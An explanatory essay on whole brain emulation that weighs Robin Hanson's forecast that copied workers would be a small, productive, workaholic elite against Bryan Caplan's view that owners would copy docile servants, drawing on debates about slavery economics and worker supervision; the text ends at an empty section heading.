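# Selecting Which Human Minds to Copy: Productivity, Docility and Love of Work in Emulated Workers

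## What it means to choose a mind for copying

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a human mind as software. Researchers would scan a person's brain in fine detail, build a computer model of its cells and connections, and run the model. The resulting software, called an emulation, would reproduce the brain's workings closely enough to behave as that person would. Anyone with the file and enough hardware could copy it. A single good worker could then fill thousands or millions of jobs, and a few originals might supply most of an economy's labour. Since the 1990s, economists and philosophers have argued about who those originals would be. Some expect a small elite of able, hard-working people. Others expect docile servants, or think that repeated selection would eventually change what workers want.

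The template for a copy can be the scanned person or a later, trained state of that person's emulation. Each copy starts with the template's memories and habits, then diverges because it has its own experiences. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) calls all the copies descended from one human a clan.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) uses "emulation" only for models that behave like the original because the same causes are at work inside them, and calls a model that matches only the outward behaviour a simulation. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can write in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably make something up, whereas an emulation would recall the event or report that it could not. An employer would care about the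 difference because diaries leave out most of what matters in a worker, such as how she takes bad news or what she does in the thirtieth year of the same job.

Engineers could make an emulation without knowing how the mind in it works. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) compares the process to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program. An employer who wanted a more patient lawyer would therefore have to find a patient lawyer to copy, because nobody would know how to make an existing emulation more patient. Selection matters so much in this debate because, at least early on, employers would have few other ways to get the traits they want.

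No one is close to copying a human mind. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain announced in *A connectomics milestone* a complete wiring map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. It is the largest brain map yet by number of neurons, but a human brain has 86 billion. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses, the junctions between neurons, is about one cubic millimetre, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. They also found no animal in which researchers had recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons at once. The Allen Institute, in *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, says human emulation is "likely a few decades away".

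The question of whom to copy arises only if the copy keeps what makes one person a better worker than another. In *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly*, Eon Systems (2026) described a model of a fly's brain steering a simulated body towards food, but conceded that the model largely lacked learning and internal states such as hunger. When people on social media claimed that year that this was an uploaded fly, the Carboncopies Foundation replied in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that a model without an individual's memories or connection strengths is a generic model. A generic human model might be useful too, but nobody would need to choose whose brain to scan for it.

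### Why copying changes hiring

An employer who hires a superb contract lawyer today fills only one post. The second post goes to someone slightly worse, and by the thousandth the firm is hiring people much closer to the average.

The standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely a trait varies across people, helps show what copying would change. On a trait with a bell-shaped spread, about two thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average, and only about one in 740 lies more than three above it. Suppose 10,000 lawyers apply for 1,000 posts and the firm can rank them perfectly. Hiring the best 1,000 would give it a staff averaging about 1.8 standard deviations above the typical applicant, while copying would let it fill every post with the single best applicant, who will usually stand about 3.9 above. Real firms rank people with a good deal of error, so the gain would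 be smaller, but all the copies would still be equally good.

Copying also favors the workers most willing to do a job. A wage today has to be high enough to attract the last person a trade needs, but with copying it only has to attract the most willing competent person. Hanson imagines a contract lawyer, already an emulation, who neither likes nor dislikes the thought of more people like herself. If somebody offers to pay for a copy, she agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living on the wages it could earn. She may agree even if the copy starts out in debt for its own hardware. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, until the wage for contract lawyers has fallen to the lowest that she, or someone like her, will take. By then many other lawyers have lost their jobs, although there are more contract lawyers than before, and a large share of them are copies of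 her.

Hanson allows that some things could slow the spread of copied workers. Newcomers learn most jobs by working beside people who already do them, which takes time, and a large family of copies that think alike may do badly in trades that depend on new ideas.

### Where selection acts

Choosing a worker to copy involves a series of choices, and the volunteers make the first. Present methods of mapping a brain's wiring work only on dead tissue, which technicians fix with chemicals, cut into very thin slices and photograph. If that is still so when human scanning begins, a lawyer who volunteers must agree to the destruction of her brain. Hanson thinks some people would agree, and suggests that many of the first might be cryonics patients, who have been kept frozen since their deaths in the hope of revival. People who dread the procedure, or the thought of a thousand selves at work, will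 rule themselves out before any employer assesses them, however good they are at their work.

Scanning is the next stage of selection, and who gets scanned depends on money. Hanson expects the first scans to be of people at the peak of their careers and later ones to be of the young, who learn better. A gifted student of twenty has more room to grow than a lawyer of fifty, but is a riskier choice because the lawyer has a record that a backer can check.

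Copies of one lawyer could then be trained at the same time in different courses, under different teachers and in different branches of law. In Hanson's scenario, those who run the training want the trainees to vary a great deal, because only the best one becomes the template. A wide spread makes the best trainee better, and only the money spent on training the failures is lost. The trainers want the finished workers to vary very little, because customers want the hundredth contract to be as sound as the first.

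After training, the chooser picks a moment as well as a person. Hanson estimates that emulations could save their state at least every five minutes of experienced time. The template might therefore be a lawyer at fifty-two, on a morning when she is rested and tax law is fresh in her mind, two years before a bitter divorce. A manager hiring today can't choose a moment this way, and employs the person through bad years too.

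The last filter applies to copies already at work. Their different experiences make them diverge, and whoever pays for the hardware decides which ones to keep running. Hanson expects most copies to be short-lived, made for a task of a few hours and then ended or retired to a much slower speed. A copy that does unusually well may itself become a template, and selection then repeats among its copies.

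### Who does the choosing

The lawyer has the first say in whether she is copied, if the law gives her one. She wants her copies to have lives they would be glad of, and she may enjoy their company and may fear competition from them. A clan of copies acting together can limit its numbers, as a software company limits copies of its product, to keep the price of its work high enough to repay the training.

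Investors who lend a copy the cost of its hardware want their money back, so in Hanson's essay they look for "the few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values". An employer who rents the copy's time wants only good work at a low price, little trouble, and the freedom to hire from another clan next year. Such an employer can tolerate a proud or stubborn worker as long as the contracts are good.

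If the law treats emulations as property, or if thieves steal a copy and run it in secret, the worker cannot quit and the owner need not pay. But the owner also has to deal with any resentment this causes, so resistance and sabotage matter more to an owner than to an employer who can end the contract.

States could forbid copying or tax it, and they could also choose templates for their own armies and offices, with loyalty as a main criterion. Some states have already tried to create a new kind of citizen without this technology. In his 1990 *Science* article *A Mechanism for Social Selection and Successful Altruism*, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon recalled that China and the Soviet Union set out to create a "new man" and ended up admitting that the old one remained. A state with emulations could find one citizen who already had the traits it wanted and copy that person, instead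 of trying to change a whole population as those governments did.

### Productivity, docility and love of work

Productivity is the value of a copy's output divided by the cost of running and supervising it. Docility is readiness to accept direction without resistance. Love of work is wanting to do the work for its own sake, even for little pay and with nobody watching. Long hours alone do not prove it, since people also work them out of fear or compulsion.

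Productivity, docility and love of work do not always go together, as three lawyers show. The first is brilliant and drafts ten contracts a day, but she turns away clients she thinks are crooked and rewrites the firm's standard clauses without asking. The second does exactly as he is told and never complains, but he regularly misses important clauses. The third loves contract law and reads about it in the evenings, but finishes only two contracts a day.

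Suppose hardware and power cost $50 a day for any of these workers. That is the subsistence wage, which just covers the cost of keeping a worker running. The slow enthusiast, who finishes two contracts a day, may ask for nothing more, so each contract costs $25. The rebel, who finishes ten, may insist on an extra $100 a day, but each of her contracts costs only $15. This is why Hanson specifies that the low wages he predicts are per product and not per hour. A fast worker who demands more pay can still be cheaper. However devoted a worker is, her daily cost cannot fall below the cost of her hardware and power. Now suppose the rebel needs a full-time minder, who costs another $150 a day. Her contracts then cost $30 each, more than the enthusiast's. Docility can therefore be worth paying for even if an employer cares only about output. How much it is worth depends on how much supervision less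 docile workers need and how much their independence brings in. The obedient mediocrity costs little per day, but the clauses missed in contracts also cost someone money.

Someone choosing a mind to copy may have to trade one trait against another, depending on how the traits are correlated. Correlation is a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two traits vary together. Height and weight are positively correlated because taller people tend to be heavier, though there are many exceptions. If productivity and docility had a correlation of zero, knowing how productive a lawyer was would not help predict how docile they were, and a large enough search could find someone high in both. If the correlation were strongly negative, such people would be very rare.

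The correlation a researcher finds will depend on what she means by docility, a word with at least three meanings. One is obedience, the readiness to accept direction. Another is mild temper, as in a docile horse that does not kick. A person can have either trait without the other. For example, a foul-tempered sergeant may carry out every order to the letter.

Simon's meaning is different again. According to *On docility* (McMillan, 2016), he took the concept from the psychologist E. C. Tolman and used it in its dictionary sense of "disposed to be taught". Simon's docile people learn readily from others and accept social influence, though they vary in both their ability to learn and their willingness to be taught. On his account, they believe many things they have never checked, as everyone does, because nobody has the time or knowledge to test every belief. Most people, for example, avoid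 hot stoves without ever having touched one. An employer has good reason to want such a worker, because she picks up a new trade quickly. But she learns from whoever is around her, so she may also learn mutiny from mutinous colleagues.

Simon wanted to explain how people could evolve to make sacrifices for others. In his model, everyone starts with *X* children. Docile people have *d* more because of the skills they learn, and *c* fewer because society also teaches them to make sacrifices that benefit others. Each docile person contributes benefits of *b*(*c*), which are shared equally by everyone, and *p* is the share of docile people in the population. A docile person then has *X* + *d* − *c* + *b*(*c*)*p* children, and anyone else has *X* + *b*(*c*)*p*. The difference is *d* − *c*, so docility spreads as long as *d* is greater than *c*. Simon called the sacrifice a "tax" on docility. Docile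 people cannot avoid it because they cannot reliably tell the lessons that help them from the lessons that harm them. He thought the same mechanism could explain why employees are often far more loyal to a firm than their pay would justify.

In Simon's model the tax has a limit, because a society that demanded more than *d* would have fewer docile people in each generation. An emulation's offspring are its copies, and if an employer or owner pays for the hardware, that payer decides how many to make. Sacrifices for the payer's benefit could then increase a worker's number of copies instead of reducing it, which would remove the limit. The limit might remain where a clan decides for itself how many copies to make.

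## Hanson's case: a small, hard-working and recognisably human elite

Robin Hanson's argument starts with a contract lawyer in his 1994 essay, who agrees to be copied again as long as the new copy would earn enough to make its life worth living. She keeps her spouse, her job and the painting on her wall, which her copies start without. Hanson grants that most people might refuse to reason this way, but wages would fall even if only a few accepted, as long as there were too many of them to band together and keep wages up.

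Suppose three lawyers do equally good work, and the least they will accept is $400, $200 and $60 a day. Hardware and power cost $50 a day. If the going wage is $300, the first lawyer drops out and the other two make copies of themselves, which pushes the wage down. The second stops when the wage reaches $200. The third carries on until it is close to $60, and by then nearly every contract lawyer at work is a copy of her. The typical lawyer now accepts far less than before because copying has selected for a willingness to live on little, even though none of the three has changed her mind about what makes a life worth living.

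Hanson argues that wages could stop falling either because no capable person thinks another copy is worth making at the current wage, or because wages have reached subsistence. At subsistence, a lower standard of living would cut a worker's output so much that she could not earn enough to cover even that. In 1994 he thought few productive people would work for subsistence wages, so if the mix of people stayed the same, their values would stop the fall before wages got that low. But the mix changes, because people who insist on higher wages make few copies.

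Once the most willing people dominate, any further fall in wages depends on how much their values shift with age or hardship. This is partly why investors would look for "extreme and pliable values" in the capable people they back. A worker who wants very little can repay a loan from a small wage, and one who adapts easily can keep repaying if the wage drops again. Hanson thought someone might try to speed up this shift in values with the equivalent of drugs, or even torture, if such methods worked, but he suspected that ordinary human variety would make them unnecessary. He argued that identical twins raised together differ more than those raised apart, and that a member of a million-copy family would try even harder to be different.

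Hanson expects workers to keep only the comforts that raise their output by more than they cost, which would not leave them as poor as possible. Over many rounds of copying, the lineages that grow are those that earn the best long-term return on whatever they spend, including what they spend on rest. A lineage that is too reluctant to copy itself falls behind, and one that copies itself wildly because it likes having more of itself around eventually falls behind too. A lawyer who gives up $5 worth of daily comfort and loses $8 worth of contracts as a result has made a bad investment.

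He applies the same reasoning to attitudes towards death. A copy might be a good gamble even if it will probably run out of money and lose its hardware. Some people would see that as dying, but others would see it as no worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much. The second group would take far more of these gambles, so their copies would multiply. He thinks the wish for children is much harder to change, although raising a child would be a poor investment when adults are so cheap to copy.

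Copies of a few people could also spread from trade to trade. If plumbers earn more than the lawyer's minimum, even after the cost of training, a lender can pay for a copy of her to train as a plumber. Hanson thought copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every kind of job if scanning were very expensive compared with copying, or if hardware were so cheap that even the earliest emulations ran very fast. These copies would have more experience than latecomers and a record employers could check. He concluded that delaying the technology would make its results less equal, because computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime and give the first emulations a bigger head start.

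The bioethicist James Hughes attacked this picture in a 2004 book, and in 2006 he and Hanson argued about it on a mailing list. Their exchange appeared as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007). Hughes asked how a world that weeds out anyone who might want a union or a minimum wage differs from radical social Darwinism. Hanson answered that he was making a forecast, not a recommendation. He added that his main argument was that emulations would cost much less than human workers, which did not require them to be more capable.

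He also said that to keep wages far above the cost of making an emulation, governments would have to stop the vast majority of emulations from ever existing. To prevent selection as well, they would have to severely limit the number of copies of any one person. This leaves Hughes's moral complaint unanswered, and it makes the forecast depend on politics. Hanson had argued in his essay that without a world government or strong treaties, some country would go ahead, and that even with them, some people would make copies in secret.

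### The thousand most productive clans

In *The Age of Em* (2016, revised 2018), Hanson shifts the emphasis from what workers will accept to what they can do. If every candidate asks for $60 a day and hardware costs $50, an employer can save at most $10 a day by finding someone more willing, but a worker who drafts twice as many contracts halves the cost of each one. So the lower wages fall, the more an employer gains by looking for ability. Willingness would still matter somewhat, because Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities, rather than all the way down to it. He expects this to happen by the time 1,000 scanned people are competing for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful small adjustments to emulated minds.

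Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. Everyone would know each of these clans by a single name, such as "John", and its members would know the other big clans well and discriminate against rarer ones. The 1,000 is a round number, and in a talk about the book he said most emulations would be copies of "the few hundred most productive humans".

Work concentrates in a few minds because a good worker can easily replace a slightly worse one. A firm that can copy a lawyer only 2 percent better than its own can replace the whole department with copies. Hanson told Gizmodo that small gains in efficiency would displace much more of the existing workforce than they do now.

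Choosing 1,000 people out of 7 to 10 billion means taking about one in every 7 to 10 million. Hanson therefore compares the typical emulation's rarity with that of billionaires, heads of state, Olympic gold medallists and Nobel laureates, though a typical emulation would live on a low wage. In the talk he guessed that emulations would look on ordinary humans with some nostalgia and gratitude but not much respect, which is how he thinks people today usually regard their ancestors.

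Hanson expects scanning to begin with people at their career peak and move on to the young. He therefore advises anyone who hopes to found a big clan to be either very productive or young and promising when the era begins.

### What the chosen would be like

Hanson expects emulations to be smart, conscientious, agreeable, extraverted, mindful, calm and gritty. He also expects them to get up early, and to be married and religious more often than people today. Selection for productivity is only part of the reason. Most working emulations would also be older than most workers now, with at least 50 years of subjective experience, and he assumes that people become more agreeable, conscientious and composed with age. They would be poor too, and poorer societies tend to put more weight on religion, hard work and respect for authority.

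A worker can be agreeable in this sense without being docile. Hanson expects emulations to behave like people who get and keep power today, who promote themselves, ask directly for what they want, flatter the boss and seldom criticise him. In the opening chapters of *The Age of Em*, he adds that they would be more defiant of rules and authority when young. He sees little profit in owning slaves when free workers cost little more than the hardware they run on. His fellow economist Bryan Caplan disagrees and expects owners to copy docile servants.

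Hanson calls these people workaholics who love their jobs, and suggests they work about 12 hours of each day that the emulation experiences. He uses a figure of 70 hours a week, or ten hours a day, in *Boost For Being Best*, a draft passage for the revised edition that he posted on his blog Overcoming Bias. There he says the best clan in a field can take a little extra leisure because of its lead over the next best.

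Some rest raises a worker's total output. In a passage that the psychiatrist Scott Alexander quotes in his *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex (2016), Hanson cites research suggesting that mental performance falls by about 0.1 percent for each minute of work and recovers by about 1 percent for each minute of rest. An hour's work then lowers performance by about 6 percent, which six minutes of rest restores, so workers should spend about a tenth of the working day on breaks. These figures quantify the 1994 argument about frills, since a worker who skipped her breaks would lose more in output than she saved in hardware time.

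An emulated workforce can work almost all the time while the workers who continue remember mostly leisure. In his talk, Hanson describes a plumber who remembers working only two hours a day for the past 20 years. Each day, when he was rested and ready, somebody made 1,000 copies of him. Each copy did one two-hour job, and only one of them went on to the next day. The clan therefore spends over 99 percent of its running time at work. The arrangement suits plumbing because a plumber seldom needs to remember yesterday's repair to do today's. It would suit the contract lawyer less well if her client expected her to remember last week's negotiations.

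Physical comforts cost very little in this world. Most emulations would work and play in virtual reality, where a beautiful office or a healthy body takes only a little extra computing, and nobody needs to feel hunger or pain. But time costs money, because an emulation uses hardware whether it is working or resting. A worker on a low wage can therefore have pleasant surroundings but not many hours off to enjoy them.

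Hanson keeps these minds close to human partly because he assumes nobody understands brains well enough to reorganise them. Engineers could find small adjustments, and he thinks some emulations might weaken their interest in sex, art or parenting. But he expects almost all of them to stay near today's range of human variation.

Hanson gave a second reason in *Alexander on Age of Em*, his reply to Alexander's review. Alexander had predicted that competition would strip workers of everything except their attention to the task. Hanson replied that many habits that look wasteful are useful. Breaks help even highly motivated workers. A wandering mind may notice a problem or an opportunity outside its assigned task. Workers who attend only to the task often lose out to colleagues who build alliances, and love and sex can help build them. He added that many of the people we admire most are already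 workaholics, and that nobody thinks them less than human.

The argument is stronger for breaks than for love or office politics. Most of Hanson's emulations at any moment are copies that will last less than a day, and an alliance is of little use to such a short-lived worker. Hanson would probably answer that employers copy whole teams together, so the copies start the day with friendships their originals made. But only the originals need time to make those friends, and they are a small minority. Hanson claims only that thoughtless workers would not be the most productive early in the era, and does not promise that this will remain true later.

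### Projecting from today's workers

To get his list of qualities, Hanson assumes that competition will pick the most productive people, looks up how more productive people differ from others today, and predicts that emulations will differ in the same direction. For example, he cites research, which Alexander also quotes, finding that painters who work by experiment do their best work at about 46 to 52, and those who work from a concept at about 24 to 34. He infers that most emulations at work will be near the peak age for their particular job. Where he can find little research, he asks people directly. In *Seeking What Work Cuts Stories*, a post on his blog, he invited readers who had worked 80 or more hours a week for at least a year to tell him what they had given up.

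Hanson calls these results "weak predictions". If his main assumptions hold, he expects his analysis to be a useful guide to at least 30 percent of future situations, and at least 10 percent if nothing is assumed. In Fitch's interview with him, *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, he puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast below one in a thousand.

The method's one real strength is that it works without a theory of why productive people have the traits they do. Whether marriage makes people work better or doing well at work makes it easier to marry, the most productive fifty-year-olds will more often be married, and so will the emulations made from them. The projection is weaker for the later scans of the young, many of whom will not have married yet, and for traits that help only in present conditions. For example, if religious people do well at work because of the friends they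 make at church, they may lose that advantage in a world where most of their acquaintances are copies.

Caplan complains on Econlib that everything depends on which people get emulated, and that no standard academic theory covers that question. Hanson's own theory is that buyers in a competitive market choose whoever gives them the most for their money. But even if he is right, that establishes only one quality of the people chosen, and he has to infer the rest.

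A reader who reviewed the book on Hardcover in June 2016 questioned that inference, because if a few hundred people supply most of the population, their individual peculiarities may matter more than any average tendency. How serious this problem is depends on the size of the correlation and the number of clans. If productivity follows a bell curve and a perfect test picks the top 1,000 of 10 billion people, they will average about 5.4 standard deviations above the mean in productivity. Their predicted average on another trait, in standard deviations above the mean, is 5.4 times that trait's correlation with productivity.

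If the correlation for grit were 0.2, an invented figure, the chosen would average about 1.1 standard deviations above other people. This is a large difference, but about one in seven of them would still have less grit than the average person. If the correlation for religiosity were 0.05, also invented, the chosen would average only 0.27 standard deviations above other people, and about four in ten would be less religious than average.

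With 1,000 clans of equal size, these exceptions would hardly matter, and the whole workforce would almost certainly be a little more religious than people are now. With two dozen equal clans, as in the 1994 essay's most concentrated case, there would be about one chance in eleven that the workforce was less religious. If a single clan had a whole trade to itself, there would be about four chances in ten that workers in that trade were less religious. Hanson expects clans to differ in size. In a passage Caplan reproduces in *Hanson's Predictions* on the blog Bet On It, Hanson says that clans which supply very large labour markets must be large, while smaller ones will more often serve niches. A few giant clans could therefore set the character of the whole workforce.

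So the objection is strongest against predictions that rest on a weak correlation, such as the one about religion, and against any prediction about a particular trade. It is weaker against predictions based on age, since age would affect every clan, although people do not all mellow at the same rate. The same reader also argued that even a real tendency may be small compared with other changes. If emulations start out 10 percent more sociable than we are, living among thousands of copies of themselves might easily change their sociability by more than that.

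Adding more clans would not remove peculiarities that all the originals share. All of them will have been scanned, and scanning will have destroyed the brains of the first. The Hardcover reader thought that these early volunteers would probably be unusual in other ways, but that this would matter little to the later society. Hanson, however, expects the first people scanned to gain an advantage from being first. If many of them were cryonics patients, as he suggests, a large part of the workforce might share whatever leads people to have their bodies frozen.

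## Caplan's case: owners would choose docile servants

Bryan Caplan accepts Hanson's premise that most workers would be copies of a tiny, hand-picked group, but he expects employers to pick very different people. In June 2016 he asked on Econlib why they would not choose "humble workaholics with minimal personal life", "robot-like" people who would serve without complaint. Hanson also expects workaholics, so the two differ mainly over humility. Caplan's workers lack the ambition that leads Hanson's typical worker to flatter the boss.

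That July, Caplan argued that most people would not regard emulations as human, so the law would not protect them. Humans would at first control which brains to copy and the conditions in which the copies woke. With no legal or moral restraint, people would follow their own interests and could own the copies outright. An owner's only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves, he argued, is that the owner does not know how much they can do. Copying would remove that reason, because the owner could make a few dozen copies, give them "life-or-death incentives", see what they achieved, and then threaten every later copy with pain for doing worse. Caplan also expected humans to stay in control, because workers bred for docility would be unlikely to organise a rebellion.

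Caplan concludes that a large majority of emulations would probably be slaves in effect, with "little human personality". He considers this a great outcome because he doubts that they would be conscious.

Hanson replied in a series of blog posts. In the first, *Caplan on Age of Em*, he allowed that emulations might be somewhat more submissive than workers today, but thought this would do little harm to his forecasts. Submission and working hours have varied a great deal in the past. Workers in rich countries accept more ranking and open dominance than most foragers would have, and between about 1820 and 1850 men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week. We still understand those men by analogy with ourselves. Only extreme docility would undermine Hanson's method, so Caplan has to show that owners would choose workers that docile.

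### Who would volunteer

Caplan's prediction about the law depends on people having little sympathy for emulations. In a later post on Econlib, he argued that people would treat emulations worse than they treat other mammals, and more like characters in a video game. His evidence was the television series The Twilight Zone, in which attitudes change at once when someone who looks human turns out to be a machine. A reader objected that fiction is very weak evidence, and recalled a story in which a man is racked with guilt for hurting a robot.

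Hanson objects that the first scans would destroy the brain. In *Caplan Debate Status* he says that the first people scanned must either see emulations as human and expect decent treatment, or die against their will. He expects scanning to begin in a society that forbids slavery, and few people at the peak of their careers would give up their brains to wake up as property.

The need for volunteers would make a slave economy harder to start, but it would not rule one out. Whoever holds a volunteer's file twenty years later need not honor what the volunteer expected. Hanson concedes that attitudes to slavery might change, and that one productive enslaved emulation would be enough, because its copies could fill every slave job. If people came to expect slavery, proud candidates would stay away and those who did not mind serving would still volunteer, so the need for volunteers guards against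 selection for docility only while volunteers can expect to be free. One of Caplan's readers suggested that owners would copy people who enjoy servitude, which raises its own moral questions.

### What a trial run tells the owner

Slave owners often combined punishments with rewards, and Caplan thinks they did so because they could not tell how much each slave could produce. As he explained on Econlib, an owner who threatens to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output has to kill 90 percent of his slaves. Copies of one person would vary less. If trials show that a lawyer can draft ten contracts a day, her owner can demand ten from every copy and will seldom have to carry out the threat.

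Hanson replied in *Oarsman Pay Parable* with the example of a galley. A boss who can watch each rower can whip the idle ones, but one who sees only when the ship arrives cannot tell a lazy crew from a headwind. Even a terrible punishment then has little effect, because rowing harder barely changes the chance of suffering it. Similarly, a trial shows the owner what the lawyer can generally do, but not whether today's contract took four hours because the client's affairs were tangled or because she was dawdling. Workers who know more about the job than their boss can therefore get better terms, a gain that economists call an information rent. Resentful workers can also do damage that is hard to trace. For example, a lawyer could bury a clause that will fail in court five years later.

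Copying would partly solve this. The owner could give one contract in twenty to a second copy and compare the results, which would add only 5 percent to costs. But a copy made from the lawyer as she is today will share her grudge, and one made from the original template will not know the client. Spot checks would therefore work best on routine contracts, where the owner needs her judgement least.

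Speed makes supervision harder still. Hanson expects a typical emulation to run about a thousand times as fast as a human brain. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's July post, calculated that an owner who checked once a day would see an ordinary worker only every three or four years of the worker's life. He compared this to sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries. The owner would need emulated overseers, and planters in the American South found even human overseers hard to control. Hanson read a collection of planters' advice to one another and reports in *Power Corrupts, Slavery Edition* that overseers were tempted to sacrifice the slaves' long-term health for the current year's harvest, because owners could see the harvest more easily. An owner could trust a docile overseer more, but the overseer would also need enough judgement to manage for years without instructions.

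### Terror and docility

Caplan argues that fear can motivate skilled minds, citing the scientists who built Stalin's atomic bomb. They could not leave, they feared execution if they failed, and in his telling they "worked like dogs" and finished quickly. Hanson replied that slave workers under Stalin and Hitler were not known for high productivity, and that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine physical work. Caplan answered that the camps existed mainly to crush enemies, so their low output is weak evidence of how well terror works when an owner wants output. He also dismissed the motivation research Hanson relies on, because it covers workers who are free to quit. When Hanson asked who would think that torture could make the world's most productive people more productive in the long run, Caplan said that he did, provided they could not quit.

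Caplan is right that studies of free workers cannot settle what happens to people who cannot leave. But his example is a single project with nothing to compare it with. The Soviet scientists may also have been moved by patriotism or professional pride, and they had stolen American designs to work from. The Americans built the first atomic bombs without facing execution. The Soviet project shows that brilliant people can do difficult work while afraid, but it does not show that fear improved their work.

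Stalin's physicists are also an odd example for Caplan to choose, because they were not humble servants. If terror works on people like them, an owner can copy the ablest person available and frighten her, and has less need to look for someone docile. But Caplan argues in his Econlib post that docile slaves are more profitable because owners need not spend resources on torturing and scaring them. He adds that slave owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers" to make them docile.

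Caplan could say that docility and terror serve different purposes. A docile clerk may follow every order but still work slowly, and threats might speed him up while his docility kept him from taking revenge. This would explain why owners in the July argument choose docile workers and also threaten them with pain. It would not explain threatening the selfless workaholic of the June post, who already works as hard as he can.

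The fast rebel and the slow enthusiast from the earlier example show when an owner would prefer a willing worker. Suppose someone owns both and pays only for their hardware, at $50 a day each. The enthusiast's contracts still cost $25 each. The rebel completes ten contracts a day, so hers cost less unless the owner spends more than $200 a day on guarding and frightening her. An owner would therefore choose the willing worker if the two were about equally able, or if coercion were expensive.

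Hanson makes a similar point in *My Caplan Turing Test*, saying that docility could be such a high priority only if rebellions were frequent and costly, which would be a reason to use free workers. The strength of that reason depends on wages. If a free lawyer accepts $60 a day and hardware costs $50, an owner saves only $10 a day by enslaving her, and a single guard at $150 a day would use up the savings on 15 lawyers. At that wage almost nobody could afford to own a worker who needed guarding, so the few slaves would have to be docile, as Caplan says, but owning them would bring little profit. If wages settled at $200, four times the cost of hardware and the top of Hanson's range, the saving would be $150 a day, enough to give each slave a guard.

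### What slave owners wanted

Hanson reviewed the economics of slavery in *The Future of Slavery*, before Caplan set out his July argument. He says that owners controlled galley slaves and field hands closely, and used threats of pain. Household slaves, craftsmen and slaves in cities had more say over how they worked, and some could earn money and eventually buy their freedom. Many in southern cities owed their owners a fixed payment, a share of their income or both, which Hanson likens to debt. He argues that owners relaxed their control where work needed judgement or goodwill, and that most emulations would do such work. An owner who only collects a monthly payment wants a slave who earns well and does not run away, and has little reason to care how meek the slave is.

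Caplan explains the same pattern differently. He thinks owners treated household slaves better because they felt sympathy for people they saw every day, and treated craftsmen better because they did not know how much the craftsmen could produce. If he is right about the craftsmen, trial copies would remove their protection, but if Hanson is right, they would keep it because the owner would still depend on their judgement.

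The economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, found mistakes in the review. Hanson had put slaves at about 10 percent of the population of the American South. Bradley Hansen gives figures ranging from about 25 percent in Tennessee to 57 percent in South Carolina, and an overview by Jenny Bourne of Carleton College puts the whole South at 32 percent in 1860. Slavery was therefore a much larger part of a modern market economy than Hanson supposed. The correction weakens his argument about complex work less, because so many southern slaves worked in the fields.

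A disagreement about credit matters more. Hanson had asked why owners did not turn slaves into debtors, who could work as they liked and pay off their own price. He suggested that credit markets had failed or, more plausibly, that close control got more work done on plantations. Bradley Hansen replied that the South had well-developed credit markets, which financed the purchase of slaves. But those loans went to planters, not slaves. According to Bourne, every southern state refused to let slaves make contracts, and by 1860 most had banned owners from freeing slaves within the state. Planters may have kept close control partly because the law left them few alternatives, so their use of it is poor evidence that it was efficient. A government that allowed people to own emulations could pass similar laws. Bradley Hansen also objected to Hanson's treatment of indentured servitude as temporary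 slavery and to his low estimate of how many enslaved children had white fathers, but these objections have little bearing on docility.

Hanson found no data on docility in slave markets, and concluded that research on how people chose slaves, like research on how employers choose workers today, puts little emphasis on it. Yet his own list of what raised a slave's price includes a guarantee against running away. Bourne says that a buyer in Louisiana could sue to cancel a sale if the slave proved to be a frequent runaway. A study quoted in *skilled slave value*, a thread on the forum CivilWarTalk, reports a 60 percent discount for known runaways and a 55 percent premium for blacksmiths. Part of that discount reflects the risk of losing the slave, and a person who never ran away might still be stubborn at work. But the discount is so large that buyers very likely cared a good deal about resistance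 too.

Resistance was also common. North (2015) points out that every slave code in the United States had rules for pursuing runaways. Southern states organised citizen patrols to keep slaves in order, which Bourne describes as a cost shared by society. By Hanson's test of whether rebellion is frequent and costly, docility should have mattered a good deal to southern owners. Yet slavery survived there, partly because owners did not bear the whole cost of control. Hanson's argument that costly resistance would favour free labour is therefore weaker where a government helps owners keep order.

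Owners may also want obedience for its own sake. Hanson concluded from the planters' advice that most threats of pain were not meant to get more work done. Planters made rules about bedtimes, washing, churchgoing and marriage, and usually punished violations with beatings. He suspects they were displaying their dominance. Emulation owners with the same tastes might choose docile workers even if those workers produced less, although Hanson expects strong competition to discourage such habits if they are wasteful.

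### Are docile people good workers?

Hanson complains that Caplan looks only at the advantages of docility. An employer has to consider the net effect of a trait, since height, for example, helps workers reach high shelves but makes it harder for them to crawl through small tunnels. Workers who never question orders save trouble, but they may do badly when a job calls for initiative or persuasion. Whether docility harms originality is a question for research on compliance. Hanson asked Caplan to name any workers who were both robot-like and exceptionally productive, and later complained that Caplan had not answered.

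The evidence Hanson did find comes from personality research, which groups docility with being submissive, dependent and pliant, and calls the group passivity. Passive people tend to be more agreeable, which Hanson counts as good for productivity in most jobs. But passivity correlates most strongly with neuroticism, the tendency to worry and become upset, and neurotic people are less productive. Passive people also tend to be less open to new ideas, which matters more in some jobs than in others.

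These correlations suggest that an employer who chose people for passivity alone would get an anxious workforce. They are weaker evidence against Caplan, because an owner who can copy one person a million times can look for an exception who is both calm and obedient. The psychological category may also be too broad, since a good sergeant accepts direction readily without being dependent.

### The audit of five pages

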